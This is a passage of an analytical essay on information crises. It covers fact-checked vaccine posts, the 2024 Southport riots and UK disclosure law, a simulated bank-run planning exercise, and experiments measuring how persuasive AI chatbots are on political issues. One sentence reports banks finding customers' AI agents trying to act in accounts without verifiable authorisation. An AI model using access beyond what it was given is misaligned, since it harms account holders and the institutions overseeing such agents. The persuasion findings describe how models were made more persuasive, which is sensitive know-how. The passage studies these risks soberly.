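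Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) tested the objection about harm in a study of vaccine content on Facebook in early 2021. They ran experiments to measure how posts changed people's willingness to be vaccinated, then combined the results with data on how many people saw each post. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, which is consistent with the objection. But the flagged posts received only 8.7 million views, and they estimated that unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines did 46 times as much damage in total. The most viewed of these unflagged posts was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, which nearly 55 million people saw. The article was accurate and came from a reputable newspaper, so neither removing falsehoods nor persuading people to believe reliable news would have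 prevented its effect.

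## The Southport riots: false reports in the absence of official information

Unlike the scientists who wrote to *The Lancet*, who gave the public a firm answer too early, officials in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool, were slow to release what they knew. In July 2024, they knew whom they had arrested for a terrible crime, but for three days they told the public only part of what they knew about the suspect's identity. By then, riots had begun.

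### From the attack to the naming of the suspect

On Monday 29 July, a 17-year-old stabbed 13 people at a children's dance class. Three girls died: Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar. The emergency call came at 11:47, and police arrested the attacker at the scene.

By early afternoon, posts on X were falsely calling the suspect a Muslim immigrant. At 16:49 an X user gave him a false name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and wrongly described him as an asylum seeker who had come by boat. Channel3 Now, a website made to look like an American news outlet, published the name, and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated it.

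The police had contradicted both the name and the boat story before anyone rioted. Serena Kennedy, then chief constable of Merseyside, described the sequence to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On the evening of the attack, the force released the suspect's age and home area and said he was originally from Cardiff, and within hours it confirmed that he was born there. The next day it announced that the name was wrong.

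On Tuesday evening about 1,000 people attended a vigil in Southport. Kennedy said that about 70 others had clearly not come to mourn. At 19:40 this group moved towards the town's mosque, which had people inside, and officers hurried to form a line around it. The violence began seven minutes later, 32 hours after the emergency call.

On Wednesday disorder broke out in London, where police made 111 arrests, and outside hotels in Manchester and Aldershot. Kennedy planned to announce the charges that night and wanted to include the suspect's religion, because people were attacking Muslims over a crime that no Muslim had committed. Her force sent a draft to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which runs prosecutions in England and Wales, at about 21:30. Local prosecutors came to police headquarters and argued against the addition for most of a 90-minute meeting. At 23:30 the CPS's national press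 team emailed to say it had no objection. Nobody saw the message because the officers were already preparing for the press conference, and Kennedy left the religion out.

Prosecutors announced the charges shortly after midnight on Thursday 1 August. Later that day a judge allowed the press to name Axel Rudakubana. The worst riots came after that. On Sunday 4 August a crowd in Rotherham tried to burn down a hotel with asylum seekers inside. According to the Law Commission's *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), the disorder injured many hundreds of people, including 300 police officers.

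### What the law allowed

*Process and guidance around publication of prosecution information* (2025), a letter to MPs from the Director of Public Prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, explained which rules applied to which facts.

| Information | Who decided on release | Risk to the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's name | A court, because he was under 18 | Not the issue; the rule protects children |
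| Age, birthplace, home area, religion | The police, if release served the public interest | None |
| An earlier conviction, referrals to the Prevent counter-terrorism programme, and the ricin and al-Qaeda manual found at his home | In effect the CPS, which expected police to accept its view of the risk | Serious, because a judge might have kept some of it from the jury |

The ban on naming a child is automatic in a youth court, but a Crown Court judge decides whether to impose it. Prosecutors asked for six more days of anonymity while they arranged protection for the suspect's family. The judge refused, partly because continued secrecy would let others "spread misinformation, in a vacuum".

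The third row comes under the Contempt of Court Act 1981. Once a suspect has been arrested, publishing anything that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the proceedings is contempt, even if the prejudice is unintended. If police had announced the earlier conviction in July, some jurors would already have read about it even if a judge later ruled that the jury should not hear it. The defence could then have asked the judge to delay or stop the trial. Rudakubana pleaded guilty only on 20 January 2025, when the trial was due to begin, so until then prosecutors had to assume that he would contest all the evidence.

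Releasing the suspect's religion carried no such risk. Parkinson wrote that nobody at the CPS had ever suggested it could prejudice the trial, whereas Kennedy told MPs that local prosecutors had opposed releasing it because of its effect on the criminal justice process. These accounts are hard to reconcile. A likely explanation is that the law made everyone more cautious than it required. Nobody can be sure whether a statement is contempt until a court decides, and the penalty can be two years in prison, so officials who are unsure usually say less.

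A criminal trial is a process for finding out the truth, and the contempt rule protects it by keeping some true information from possible jurors, which means keeping it from everyone. In Southport, this made it harder for frightened people to learn what had happened in their town. But the conflict was smaller than it looked. Releasing the facts that might have calmed people would not have harmed the trial, and the potentially prejudicial facts would have done little to calm a crowd outside a mosque.

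Police did not disclose until October that they had found ricin and an al-Qaeda manual. When they did, some politicians accused the authorities of a cover-up.

### How far the false claims spread

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, has the fullest collection of figures. Between 29 July and 9 August, false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X. An impression is one display of a post, so a heavy user may account for dozens, and many of the users were probably abroad.

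The committee also reports that people saw the false name 420,000 times across social media, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. The second figure, about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom, is nearly meaningless because it adds up the followers of every account or page where the name appeared, counting some people many times and including others who never saw it.

The 420,000 figure is far smaller than the 155 million. The counts come from different researchers and may not be comparable, but the gap suggests that most people saw a vaguer version of the rumour, that a Muslim or a migrant had carried out the attack. Police could refute a name in one sentence, but refuting the vaguer claim required the information that Kennedy left out.

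Platforms also recommended the name to people who had not looked for it. It appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches. TikTok said it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day, and admitted it would have liked to be faster. Its moderators had been concentrating on videos. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement, but did not activate its crisis protocol until 5 August, a week after the attack and after the worst weekend of rioting. X lets users attach corrections called Community Notes to posts. Campaigners checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that spread harmful or misleading content and found a note on about one of them (0.1%).

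The committee suspected that platforms had profited from the unrest. The same campaigners estimated that the five accounts could have earned X about £28,000 a day in advertising, a trivial sum for a company of its size. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting. It is more plausible that their ranking systems promoted whatever held people's attention on 29 July, as they do every day.

### Why people rioted

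The committee said it had "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part in driving the violence. It also called for more research into how far those algorithms spread harm, and the report does not specify how many of the 155 million impressions came from recommendations. There is strong evidence that platforms promoted the falsehood, but no strong evidence of how many people rioted because of it.

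One witness, from a charity for immigrants, warned MPs against blaming the medium, asking whether we would blame pigeons if they had carried the message. People did write the posts and throw the bricks, but social media platforms, unlike pigeons, can pick out the most inflammatory messages and show them to strangers.

Deliberate agitation played a part. At 20:30 on the first evening Lucy Connolly, a childminder, posted a call for mass deportation and told people to set fire to hotels for all she cared. A court later jailed her for 31 months for inciting racial hatred. Kennedy's officers saw calls, some in far-right channels, to gather at ten places on three dates. The variety suggests many agitators and no single plan. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, a summary by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, of its second report on the riots, likewise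 reports no conclusive evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the disorder. Most of those who took part lived locally.

Other people spread the rumour without provable intent to deceive. Police arrested one X user on suspicion of sending a false communication, an offence that applies only to senders who know the message is false. They did not bring charges because the evidence was insufficient.

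The inspectorate also concluded that participation was mainly unrelated to ideology or political views. This is hard to reconcile with how often rioters targeted mosques and asylum hotels. The false story gave people a reason to attack the Southport mosque only if they already held Muslims in general responsible for what one Muslim does, and correcting the story would not have changed that belief.

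The official public inquiry has not yet dealt with these questions. Its first report, from April 2026, covers the attack and the events before it. The report also criticises X for showing no "self-critical reflection" and for being less willing to cooperate than almost every other organisation involved. The second phase will look more closely at the internet and social media, and its report is due in 2027 (Yan, 2026, *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*).

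### Would earlier disclosure have prevented the violence?

The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) that the lack of information had created a vacuum in which misinformation could grow. This finding concerns the spread of misinformation, not the escalation of the disorder. When asked whether saying more on 29 July might have stopped the disorder from escalating, Kennedy answered that it was "difficult to say".

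The sequence of events gives some reason to doubt that earlier official information would have prevented the riots. Police had said that the suspect was born in Cardiff and that the name being shared was false, and 70 people marched on the mosque anyway. The press named Rudakubana on 1 August, and the worst riots followed. But the false story had been spreading for three days by then, and people who have already marched over a claim are slow to give it up, so an earlier correction might still have worked.

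The closest comparison is from May 2025, when a man drove a car into a crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Within a few hours, the same police force announced that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. Rumours of a terrorist attack faded and nobody rioted. This is weak evidence that prompt disclosure prevents riots, because people hostile to migrants had no reason to riot over that suspect. A fair test would need a case in which the police promptly disclose a fact that potential rioters do not want to hear.

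With earlier disclosure, fewer people would probably have believed the story and some later crowds might have been smaller, but there is no evidence in the record that it would have prevented the attack on the Southport mosque.

### New guidance on suspects and contempt

In August 2025 police leaders issued interim guidance, which the College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) summarises. Under the guidance, when police charge someone in a high-profile or sensitive case, they should confirm the person's nationality or ethnicity if there is a policing purpose, such as countering a rumour that is raising tension. The Home Office decides whether to confirm immigration status. The guidance changes police practice more than the law. Hyphen's *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects’ ethnicity* (2025) points out that no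 law had stopped police from releasing such details after a charge.

The guidance would not have helped on the night of the mosque attack, because it applies only once a suspect has been charged, and prosecutors charged Rudakubana about 28 hours after the violence began. It covers a suspect's ethnicity and nationality, but the dispute that week was about his religion.

The family of one of the murdered girls called ethnicity "completely irrelevant", and anti-racism campaigners quoted in the Morning Star's *New police guidance to release suspects' ethnicity ‘inhumane’* objected more strongly to the guidance. Announcing that a suspect is not a Muslim may calm people in the short term, but it also implies that the suspect's religion matters.

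When police disclose some suspects' ethnicity, people can also draw conclusions from their silence about others. Suppose 80 of every 100 suspects in such cases are white British, and police disclose the ethnicity of 90% of them but only half of the others. Police will then stay silent about 8 white British suspects and 10 others. So when police say nothing, the chance that the suspect is not white British rises from 20% to 56%. Forces can avoid this only by applying the guidance in the same way whatever the suspect's ethnicity, as the College of Policing says they must.

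The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, proposed a larger change in November 2025. Proceedings would become active when a suspect is charged instead of when they are arrested, so the strict rule on publication would not have applied during the first two and a half days in Southport. Deliberate interference with justice would still be contempt at any stage. The Law Commission's *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws* says that publishing a suspect's name, age, nationality, ethnicity, religion or immigration status will generally not create a serious risk of prejudice. The Commission did not exempt any of these categories entirely, because immigration status, for example, could be central to a trial for an immigration offence. It also rejected a special defence for publishing in the interest of public safety. The government must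 decide whether to legislate.

The proposed change, meant to reduce false rumours about suspects, could leave newspapers freer to spread them, though libel law would still apply. In 2010 British newspapers vilified Christopher Jefferies, a retired teacher whom police had arrested for the murder of his tenant. He was innocent, and police never charged him. Two newspapers were later fined for contempt over their coverage. Under the proposed rule, prosecutors would have had to prove that the papers intended to interfere with justice, which is much harder.

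### What platforms must do in a crisis

Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act nine months before the riots, but much of it was not yet in force. If fully in force, it would have required platforms to deal with illegal posts, such as calls to burn hotels. It would not have covered the false claims about the suspect's identity, because Parliament had left out material that is legal but harmful to adults. The minister for online safety told the committee that the Act would still have made a "real" difference. The inspectorate disagreed, saying the Act will have little effect on fast-moving disorder unless someone can remove illegal content immediately.

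The committee recommended that platforms reduce the visibility of misinformation once fact-checkers have identified it, with stricter measures in a crisis. It also said that neither governments nor companies should be "arbiters of truth". Someone still has to decide what to demote, even though demotion is milder than deletion. At 17:00 on 29 July a fact-checker could not have shown that the name was false, because only officials knew the real one. To limit its spread, a platform would have had to demote claims for being unverified, which would also have slowed accurate reports from witnesses.

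Ofcom, the regulator, told the committee that it would require companies to have crisis protocols. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 while the government resisted. Two months later, Perry's *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* (2026) still called for a change in the law so that Ofcom could enforce such protocols instead of leaving them voluntary. Perry, who works at the think tank Demos, sees the same pattern in the 2026 unrest in Southampton and Belfast, but gives no evidence that missing details about a suspect mattered as much there.

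Police chiefs and inspectors disagree about who should act first. The inspectorate wants forces to counter false stories themselves and to communicate the facts "repeatedly, continuously and effectively", according to Press Gazette's *Police told to do better to fill information void*. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that police "cannot and should not regulate social media" (Police Professional's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*). Both can be right, since police can publish facts without regulating what others post.

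### Information as critical infrastructure

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) argues that the UK should treat its information environment as critical democratic infrastructure. It says that people need reliable facts most in elections and emergencies, when small delays do the most damage, and that no single institution is responsible for making such facts visible. It proposes a statutory Information Resilience Unit to coordinate the response to information emergencies, with thresholds and procedures agreed in advance. Large platforms would have to give more prominence to high-quality information during defined periods of risk.

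Southport supports part of this. A body with the authority to settle the dispute about religion might have done so within minutes. But the police and the CPS were already in the same building, and the permission they needed was in an unread email. A new unit could have just added another participant to the meeting. A short list of facts that police may always consider releasing, agreed in advance, would have addressed the problem more simply, and the Law Commission's list is close to that.

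The proposal on prominence is riskier, because it again leaves open who decides which information is reliable. A government allowed to classify its preferred sources as infrastructure could treat critics of those sources as a threat to that infrastructure. Attenborough (2025) makes a related objection in *Southport riot report undermines far-right narrative*, an article for the Free Speech Union. He thinks the inspectorate's recommendations could lead to a crackdown on speech. Full Fact asks for clear criteria and transparent triggers, which would help, but it also has an interest in the outcome because it wants accredited fact-checkers to have better access to platforms' data.

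Its proposal for regular stress tests is easier to accept, because a test gives nobody power over what other people say. But tests achieve little unless someone then changes the procedures. Tech Policy Press reports that earlier planning exercises had anticipated dynamics like those of the Southport riots, yet in July 2024 police and prosecutors were still relying on a media protocol that was nearly 20 years old.

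## A simulated bank run: planning for crises of information

In September 2025, Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government for one such planning exercise. The experts invented four crises and worked out how failures of information might start them or make them worse. In the first, a bank run pushes the British financial system towards collapse within a day. In the second, deepfakes falsely blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In the third, courts can no longer verify digital evidence. In the fourth, a foreign technology power cripples essential services through its control of digital infrastructure. Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) had called for a fresh analysis of such threats seven months earlier.

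### Systems mapping and red-teaming

A systems map is a diagram of who influences whom. For a bank run, the mapmakers might start by listing depositors, banks, the Treasury, reporters, platforms and a hostile state. They draw an arrow wherever one affects another and note what passes along it, such as money or a rumour. In the 2020 exercise, CSER marked adversaries in red, groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, and the public and other affected groups in green. The mapmakers then look for weak points, add measures that might help in yellow, and trace how each measure would affect the rest of the map.

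Maps are especially good at revealing loops that a list of separate threats would hide. For example, withdrawals slow down a bank's app, the slow app makes the bank look like it is failing, and worried customers withdraw more.

Red-teaming adds a thinking adversary to the exercise. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes a version in which participants split into a red team of hostile outsiders, who probe for weaknesses, and a blue team that defends. In a banking exercise, the red team might have six months and a modest budget to destroy confidence in one bank. It attacks a weak point on the map, the blue team responds with the powers that real institutions have, and the red team adapts. NATO StratCom COE's *Enhancing Organisational Capability* adapts the method to hostile influence campaigns and recommends it for both local and national preparedness planning. A red team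 can also attack a plan's assumptions. CECAN's *Policy red teaming* describes an October 2025 session that challenged the assumptions in Finland's preparations for the possible collapse of an Atlantic ocean current.

### From a rumour to a run

The bank-run scenario, as Tech Policy Press describes it, starts slowly. Hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks, most of them with some basis in fact. Then small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light, and the campaign presents them as evidence of a cover-up. Official reassurance stops working, since a denial is just what people expect from a cover-up. (Only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy.)

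Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. So many customers move money at once that they overload the banks' systems. One bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as proof that the whole banking system is collapsing. The bank may have been sound when the rumours began, but the withdrawals have put it in real trouble.

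That last step has a close precedent. In September 2007 the BBC accurately reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside the branches until the government guaranteed their deposits four days later.

The hostile campaign is the least documented part. *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told a Bank of England conference that attempts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely. This is an informed opinion without an estimate of how often such attempts happen. Some evidence suggests that customers would respond to such a campaign. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that a group called Say No to Disinfo showed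 AI-generated rumours to British bank customers. A third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27% "somewhat likely". But they were stating intentions just after seeing the rumours, and many would probably have done nothing.

### Why people run from a sound bank

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how a run can destroy a healthy bank even if every customer behaves sensibly. Suppose 100 people each have £1,000 in a bank that holds £20,000 in cash and £90,000 in good loans. The bank can repay everyone and have £10,000 left over, provided it can wait for its borrowers to pay. If it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only 60 pence for each pound it is owed.

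This bank can survive 35 withdrawals. It pays 20 customers from its cash and sells £25,000 of loans to pay the other 15, which leaves £65,000 of loans for the 65 customers who stayed. After the 36th withdrawal, it no longer has enough to repay the customers who stay. If everyone runs, it raises £74,000, pays 74 people in full and leaves 26 with nothing.

Suppose a customer knows that all the loans are good. Withdrawing when there is no run costs perhaps £5 in lost interest. Staying at home during a full run means giving up a 74% chance of recovering £1,000, which is worth £740. Withdrawing is therefore the better bet if the customer thinks the chance of a full run is above about 0.7%.

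This makes a run harder to stop than an ordinary rumour, because the customer in the example has no false belief to correct. To stay calm, customers need to know that the bank is sound and that other customers know it and will leave their money in. An accurate statement that reaches only half of them may not be enough.

Deposit insurance solves most of this problem without changing anyone's beliefs about the bank. Britain guarantees up to £120,000 per person at each bank, so an insured customer who waits risks a delay but not the loss of their savings. Insurance works less well for companies with large balances and for anyone who can't go a week without money for food and rent.

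### Metro Bank and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank, a British high-street bank, was in trouble. Some customers withdrew their money, although the bank was solvent. Tech Policy Press points out that a real fall in the bank's share price made the rumour more credible. The shares had fallen largely because Metro Bank had admitted in January to misjudging the risk of some of its loans. Days after the rumours, investors put in £375 million and the bank survived.

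On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Together, the two sums were about 85% of its deposits. Deposit insurance did little to hold customers back because more than nine-tenths of the deposits were uninsured.

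In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), the economist Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their stock market value during it, even after accounting for losses on bonds and for uninsured deposits. The effect was stronger at banks that were already weak by those measures. Hour by hour, heavier discussion of a bank also preceded falls in its share price, and tweets from the start-up community, many of whom were probably depositors, had a larger effect. This is good evidence that social media sped up the run, but much weaker evidence about disinformation, because the most important message, that the bank had lost a lot of money, was true.

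Older runs fit the same pattern. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysed more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted failure better than panic alone. A false rumour is therefore most dangerous to a bank that is already in some trouble. The scenario would be more convincing if its hostile state had targeted such a bank, as a competent red team surely would.

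History may be a poor guide if runs become much faster. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that customers' AI agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A run started this way could happen without public panic. Large banks told Barr they had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation.

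Precautions that are sensible for one household can also cause problems when many households take them at once. The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026), a column published after a week of alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks, discusses what people should do if digital banking fails. It is prudent for a household to keep £200 in a drawer, but if 20 million households withdrew that much in the same week, they would take out £4 billion. Some of them would find empty cash machines and wrongly conclude that the banking system was failing.

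### What deepfakes add

Customers of Metro Bank and Silicon Valley Bank panicked without any deepfakes. Deepfakes would matter more in the scenario because they can make a false message seem to come from someone people already trust. Scammers have used fabricated videos of Martin Lewis, Britain's best-known consumer finance adviser, and one victim put £76,000 into a nonexistent investment fund. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A fake video of Lewis telling people to empty their accounts would use the same technique, but millions of people could check it with each other and with him.

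Deepfakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, a benefit to liars that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". *The Generative AI Paradox* adds that delay can be enough for the liar, because disputes over authenticity take time to settle. In a banking crisis, executives who had hidden losses could call a leaked recording fake for the two days they needed to sell their shares. Honest officials might not be believed either, because frightened customers could mistake a real video of the Bank of England's governor for a fake.

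The best evidence on the liar's dividend is mixed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in which politicians responded to reports of a scandal by falsely calling them misinformation. These denials won back some support when the report was in writing, but not when there was video. People evidently still trusted video, though the experiments took place before convincing fakes became cheap to make.

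Cooke (2026) reports a Demos finding that 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had ever seen a deepfake. Demos considered this a worrying lack of confidence, but "unsure" is arguably the correct answer for nearly everyone, because viewers don't notice a good deepfake. The danger is that people go from doubting unfamiliar videos to doubting every video, including the governor's.

*The Generative AI Paradox* recommends that institutions rely less on whether something looks authentic and more on how it reached them. A bank can require a call to a known number before any large transfer, even if the request comes from a familiar face on video. The Bank of England could similarly tell the public, well before any crisis, where it will publish its emergency statements.

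### Seven areas for intervention

When the 30 experts added possible remedies to their maps, the same seven areas came up in all four scenarios. The table shows how they apply to the bank run.

| Area | What it could interrupt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Local and regional news | The slow campaign against the banks, by giving people a familiar source to check | Rebuilding takes years, and few local reporters can analyse a bank's accounts |
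| Media and information literacy | The forwarding of rumours | A well-informed customer may still run because others are running |
| Provenance of content and data | Deepfakes of financial figures | Signatures don't help with text messages or misleading true stories |
| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | The thefts and the app failures | An app that never fails also lets money leave faster |
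| AI risk management | The production of fakes and AI-assisted theft | A hostile state can use its own models |
| Crisis protocols for platforms | The spread of panic | Removing posts about a cover-up can look like part of it |
| Government and regulatory preparedness | The failure of reassurance, and the alarm when a bank needs support | It depends on trust that the campaign has already damaged |

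Preventing the thefts would probably do most to stop this particular story, because the campaign would have no recent fact to exploit. Preparing officials would probably be the next most effective step. Full Fact complains that the UK has no clear system for resolving uncertainty during high-pressure democratic moments, and Perry's article for Tech Policy Press proposes adding information crises to the government's framework for civil emergencies.

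The seven headings do not include deposit insurance or emergency lending to sound banks, the two measures that directly change a depositor's incentives. The omission is understandable because the list covers what all four scenarios have in common, and deposit insurance would not help with a corrupted court record. But it makes the list a poor starting point for an official trying to prevent bank runs.

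The results of the exercise also matched much of what its organisers already believed. The Demos paper from February 2025 had named mass digitisation, weakened news organisations and foreign influence as vulnerabilities, and all three reappeared among the risks in the maps. This is not independent confirmation, because the maps contained only what the experts put in them, though the experts may have agreed because the diagnosis is right.

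### The threshold argument

In the 2023 paper, Seger makes an unusual case for prioritizing epistemic security, based on the threshold a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. If that threshold rises while the actual level of epistemic security stays the same, a society that used to cope will eventually stop coping, even though its newspapers, scientists and officials are no worse than before. She does not claim that the present state of epistemic security is especially bad or that threats to it will get much worse.

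Bank runs show how the time available to respond to a crisis has shrunk. In 2007 the British government needed four days to give Northern Rock's customers a guarantee they believed, and the bank was still open when it came. An equally fast response would have been far too late for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when customers tried to withdraw most of their money in less than two days.

If Seger is right, stable indicators are less reassuring than they look, because trust in news can stay at 40% for years while the need for quick, trusted information grows. Her argument also suggests lowering the threshold of information people need, which doesn't require improving the information itself. Deposit insurance does this, because insured savers can be completely wrong about their bank without coming to harm.

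The argument's weakness is that people may recognise the threshold only after a society has fallen below it. If the outcome of each crisis is the only measure of whether epistemic security was sufficient, no evidence could count against the argument. To test it, someone has to state the threshold and the society's level of epistemic security before the crisis.

Correction time is the most promising measure that *The Generative AI Paradox* proposes for this purpose. It takes account of whether the correction reaches the people who saw the original. In a bank run, the threshold is also a length of time. If a bank can pay out for 30 hours before it must close, the authorities have less than 30 hours to reach most depositors with a statement they believe. A central bank could use the bank's accounts to estimate how long it can pay out, and drills to estimate how long a correction would take.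 Security is declining if correction times lengthen, as the paper predicts they will. Seger's threshold is rising if banks empty faster while correction times hold steady.

A threshold is harder to find for the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin, because the benefit of raising that share depends on how close it is to 100%. Suppose 1 in 100 videos that appear to show the governor of the Bank of England is fake, and fakes never carry a valid signature. If the Bank signs 20% of its genuine videos, an unsigned one still has only about a 1.2% chance of being fake, so viewers learn almost nothing from the missing signature. If it signs 99%, the chance is about 50%. A country could therefore spend years raising this share with little benefit, because most of the gain comes when the share is close to 100%.

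The cost of verification is also an ambiguous measure. If banks spend twice as much on checking transfers, fraud may have become more common or the banks may have become more careful, so the measure would need to be paired with a count of the frauds that got through. These numbers don't combine into one level of epistemic security for a whole society. There is probably no single threshold for adequate security either, because a country might establish the facts quickly enough for a bank run but far too slowly for a chemical attack.

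### Plausible stories and actual probabilities

Tech Policy Press emphasises that every step in the bank-run scenario has a basis in real conditions. That makes each step plausible, but the scenario happens only if all of them do. If there are six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance, or 53% if each step has a 90% chance. Adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it also makes it less probable. A bank run could start in many other ways, so the chance of some run is higher than the chance of this one.

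The article also says that if the scenario has not yet happened, this is because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned". That explanation would fit any event that hasn't happened, so it cannot be wrong and gives no reason to expect a run.

According to Seger, the 2025 project used its methods "to predict scenarios and test interventions". Tech Policy Press calls similar earlier work predictive, citing communication failures during COVID-19 as well as the Southport riots. The pandemic scenario deserves credit. Although the 2020 report came out during the pandemic, the newsletter distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) dates the scenario to 2018 and says it already included speculation about the disease's origin.

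Any judgment of the method must also count its misses. The other five scenarios in the 2020 report were a character assassination, a state campaign of fake news, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. Smear campaigns and state propaganda were common long before the workshops, so they hardly count as predictions. Britain has had neither an economic collapse nor ethnic cleansing, though the 2024 riots resembled the early stages of the latter. Nobody has shown that the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. Overall, the report had one clear success and one partial success, and it predicted nothing surprising.

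Such a record could easily arise by chance. If each of six broad scenarios has a one-in-three chance of resembling something that happens within a few years, there is about a 65% chance that at least two will. The scenarios had no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them properly.

Counts of real incidents have a similar gap. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports a count by CETaS for July 2024 to December 2025. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre's call for a government strategy to deal with such threats. Fifteen cases show that the problem is real. Measuring how common it is would also require the number of major crises without such threats, and judging how much it matters would require some evidence that the AI content made the 15 crises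 worse.

The claim to have tested interventions is also too strong. Experts placed remedies on a diagram and judged what would follow. This is a good way to find side effects that a single department would overlook, but it cannot show how many depositors a platform's crisis protocol would calm.

Other practitioners claim less for these methods. Air Force Times' *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* says that simulations reveal how people might behave under stress rather than predict the future. *Appraising cascading systemic risks*, a mapping study with 36 experts on air quality, biosecurity and food security, goes further and says that such risks are too complex for the usual kind of probability assessment. Its experts instead identified "watchpoints", data that people can monitor to see whether a risk is growing. For a bank run, these might include the uninsured share of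 deposits and how many hours a bank could keep paying withdrawals.

Watchpoints are useful, but complexity is not a good reason to avoid probabilities altogether. Each of the 30 experts could have written down an estimate of the chance that rumours would force a British bank to seek emergency support before 2031. The answers would have varied widely and many would have been poor, but in 2031 someone could have checked them.

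## Experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments can measure how people react to a persuasive message, whereas planning exercises rely on experts' guesses. Researchers ask people for an opinion, have them chat with an AI model instructed to change it, and then ask again. They randomly assign participants to the persuasive model or a comparison group, so any sizeable difference between the groups afterwards was very probably caused by the model. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion and manipulation among three main ways AI could damage humanity's ability to form accurate beliefs.

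### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged between 2 and 10 rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They could collect their fee after two rounds but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Some other participants instead read a 200-word model-written message, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

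Persuasive conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with the control group. This figure measures the shift in the average rating, not the share of people who changed sides, so everyone could have moved a little or a few people could have moved a lot. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The study's main purpose was to find out what makes a model more persuasive.

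| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
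| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. The draft-picking method is also a form of post-training, because it uses a second model that has learned which replies change minds from earlier conversations. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so safeguards at the big AI companies would not stop a determined propagandist.

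Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about it. The personalised models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party, but no method of using this information increased persuasion by more than one point. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages might be more persuasive, but the study could not test that.

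### More claims, more of them wrong

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. Instructing the models to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well.

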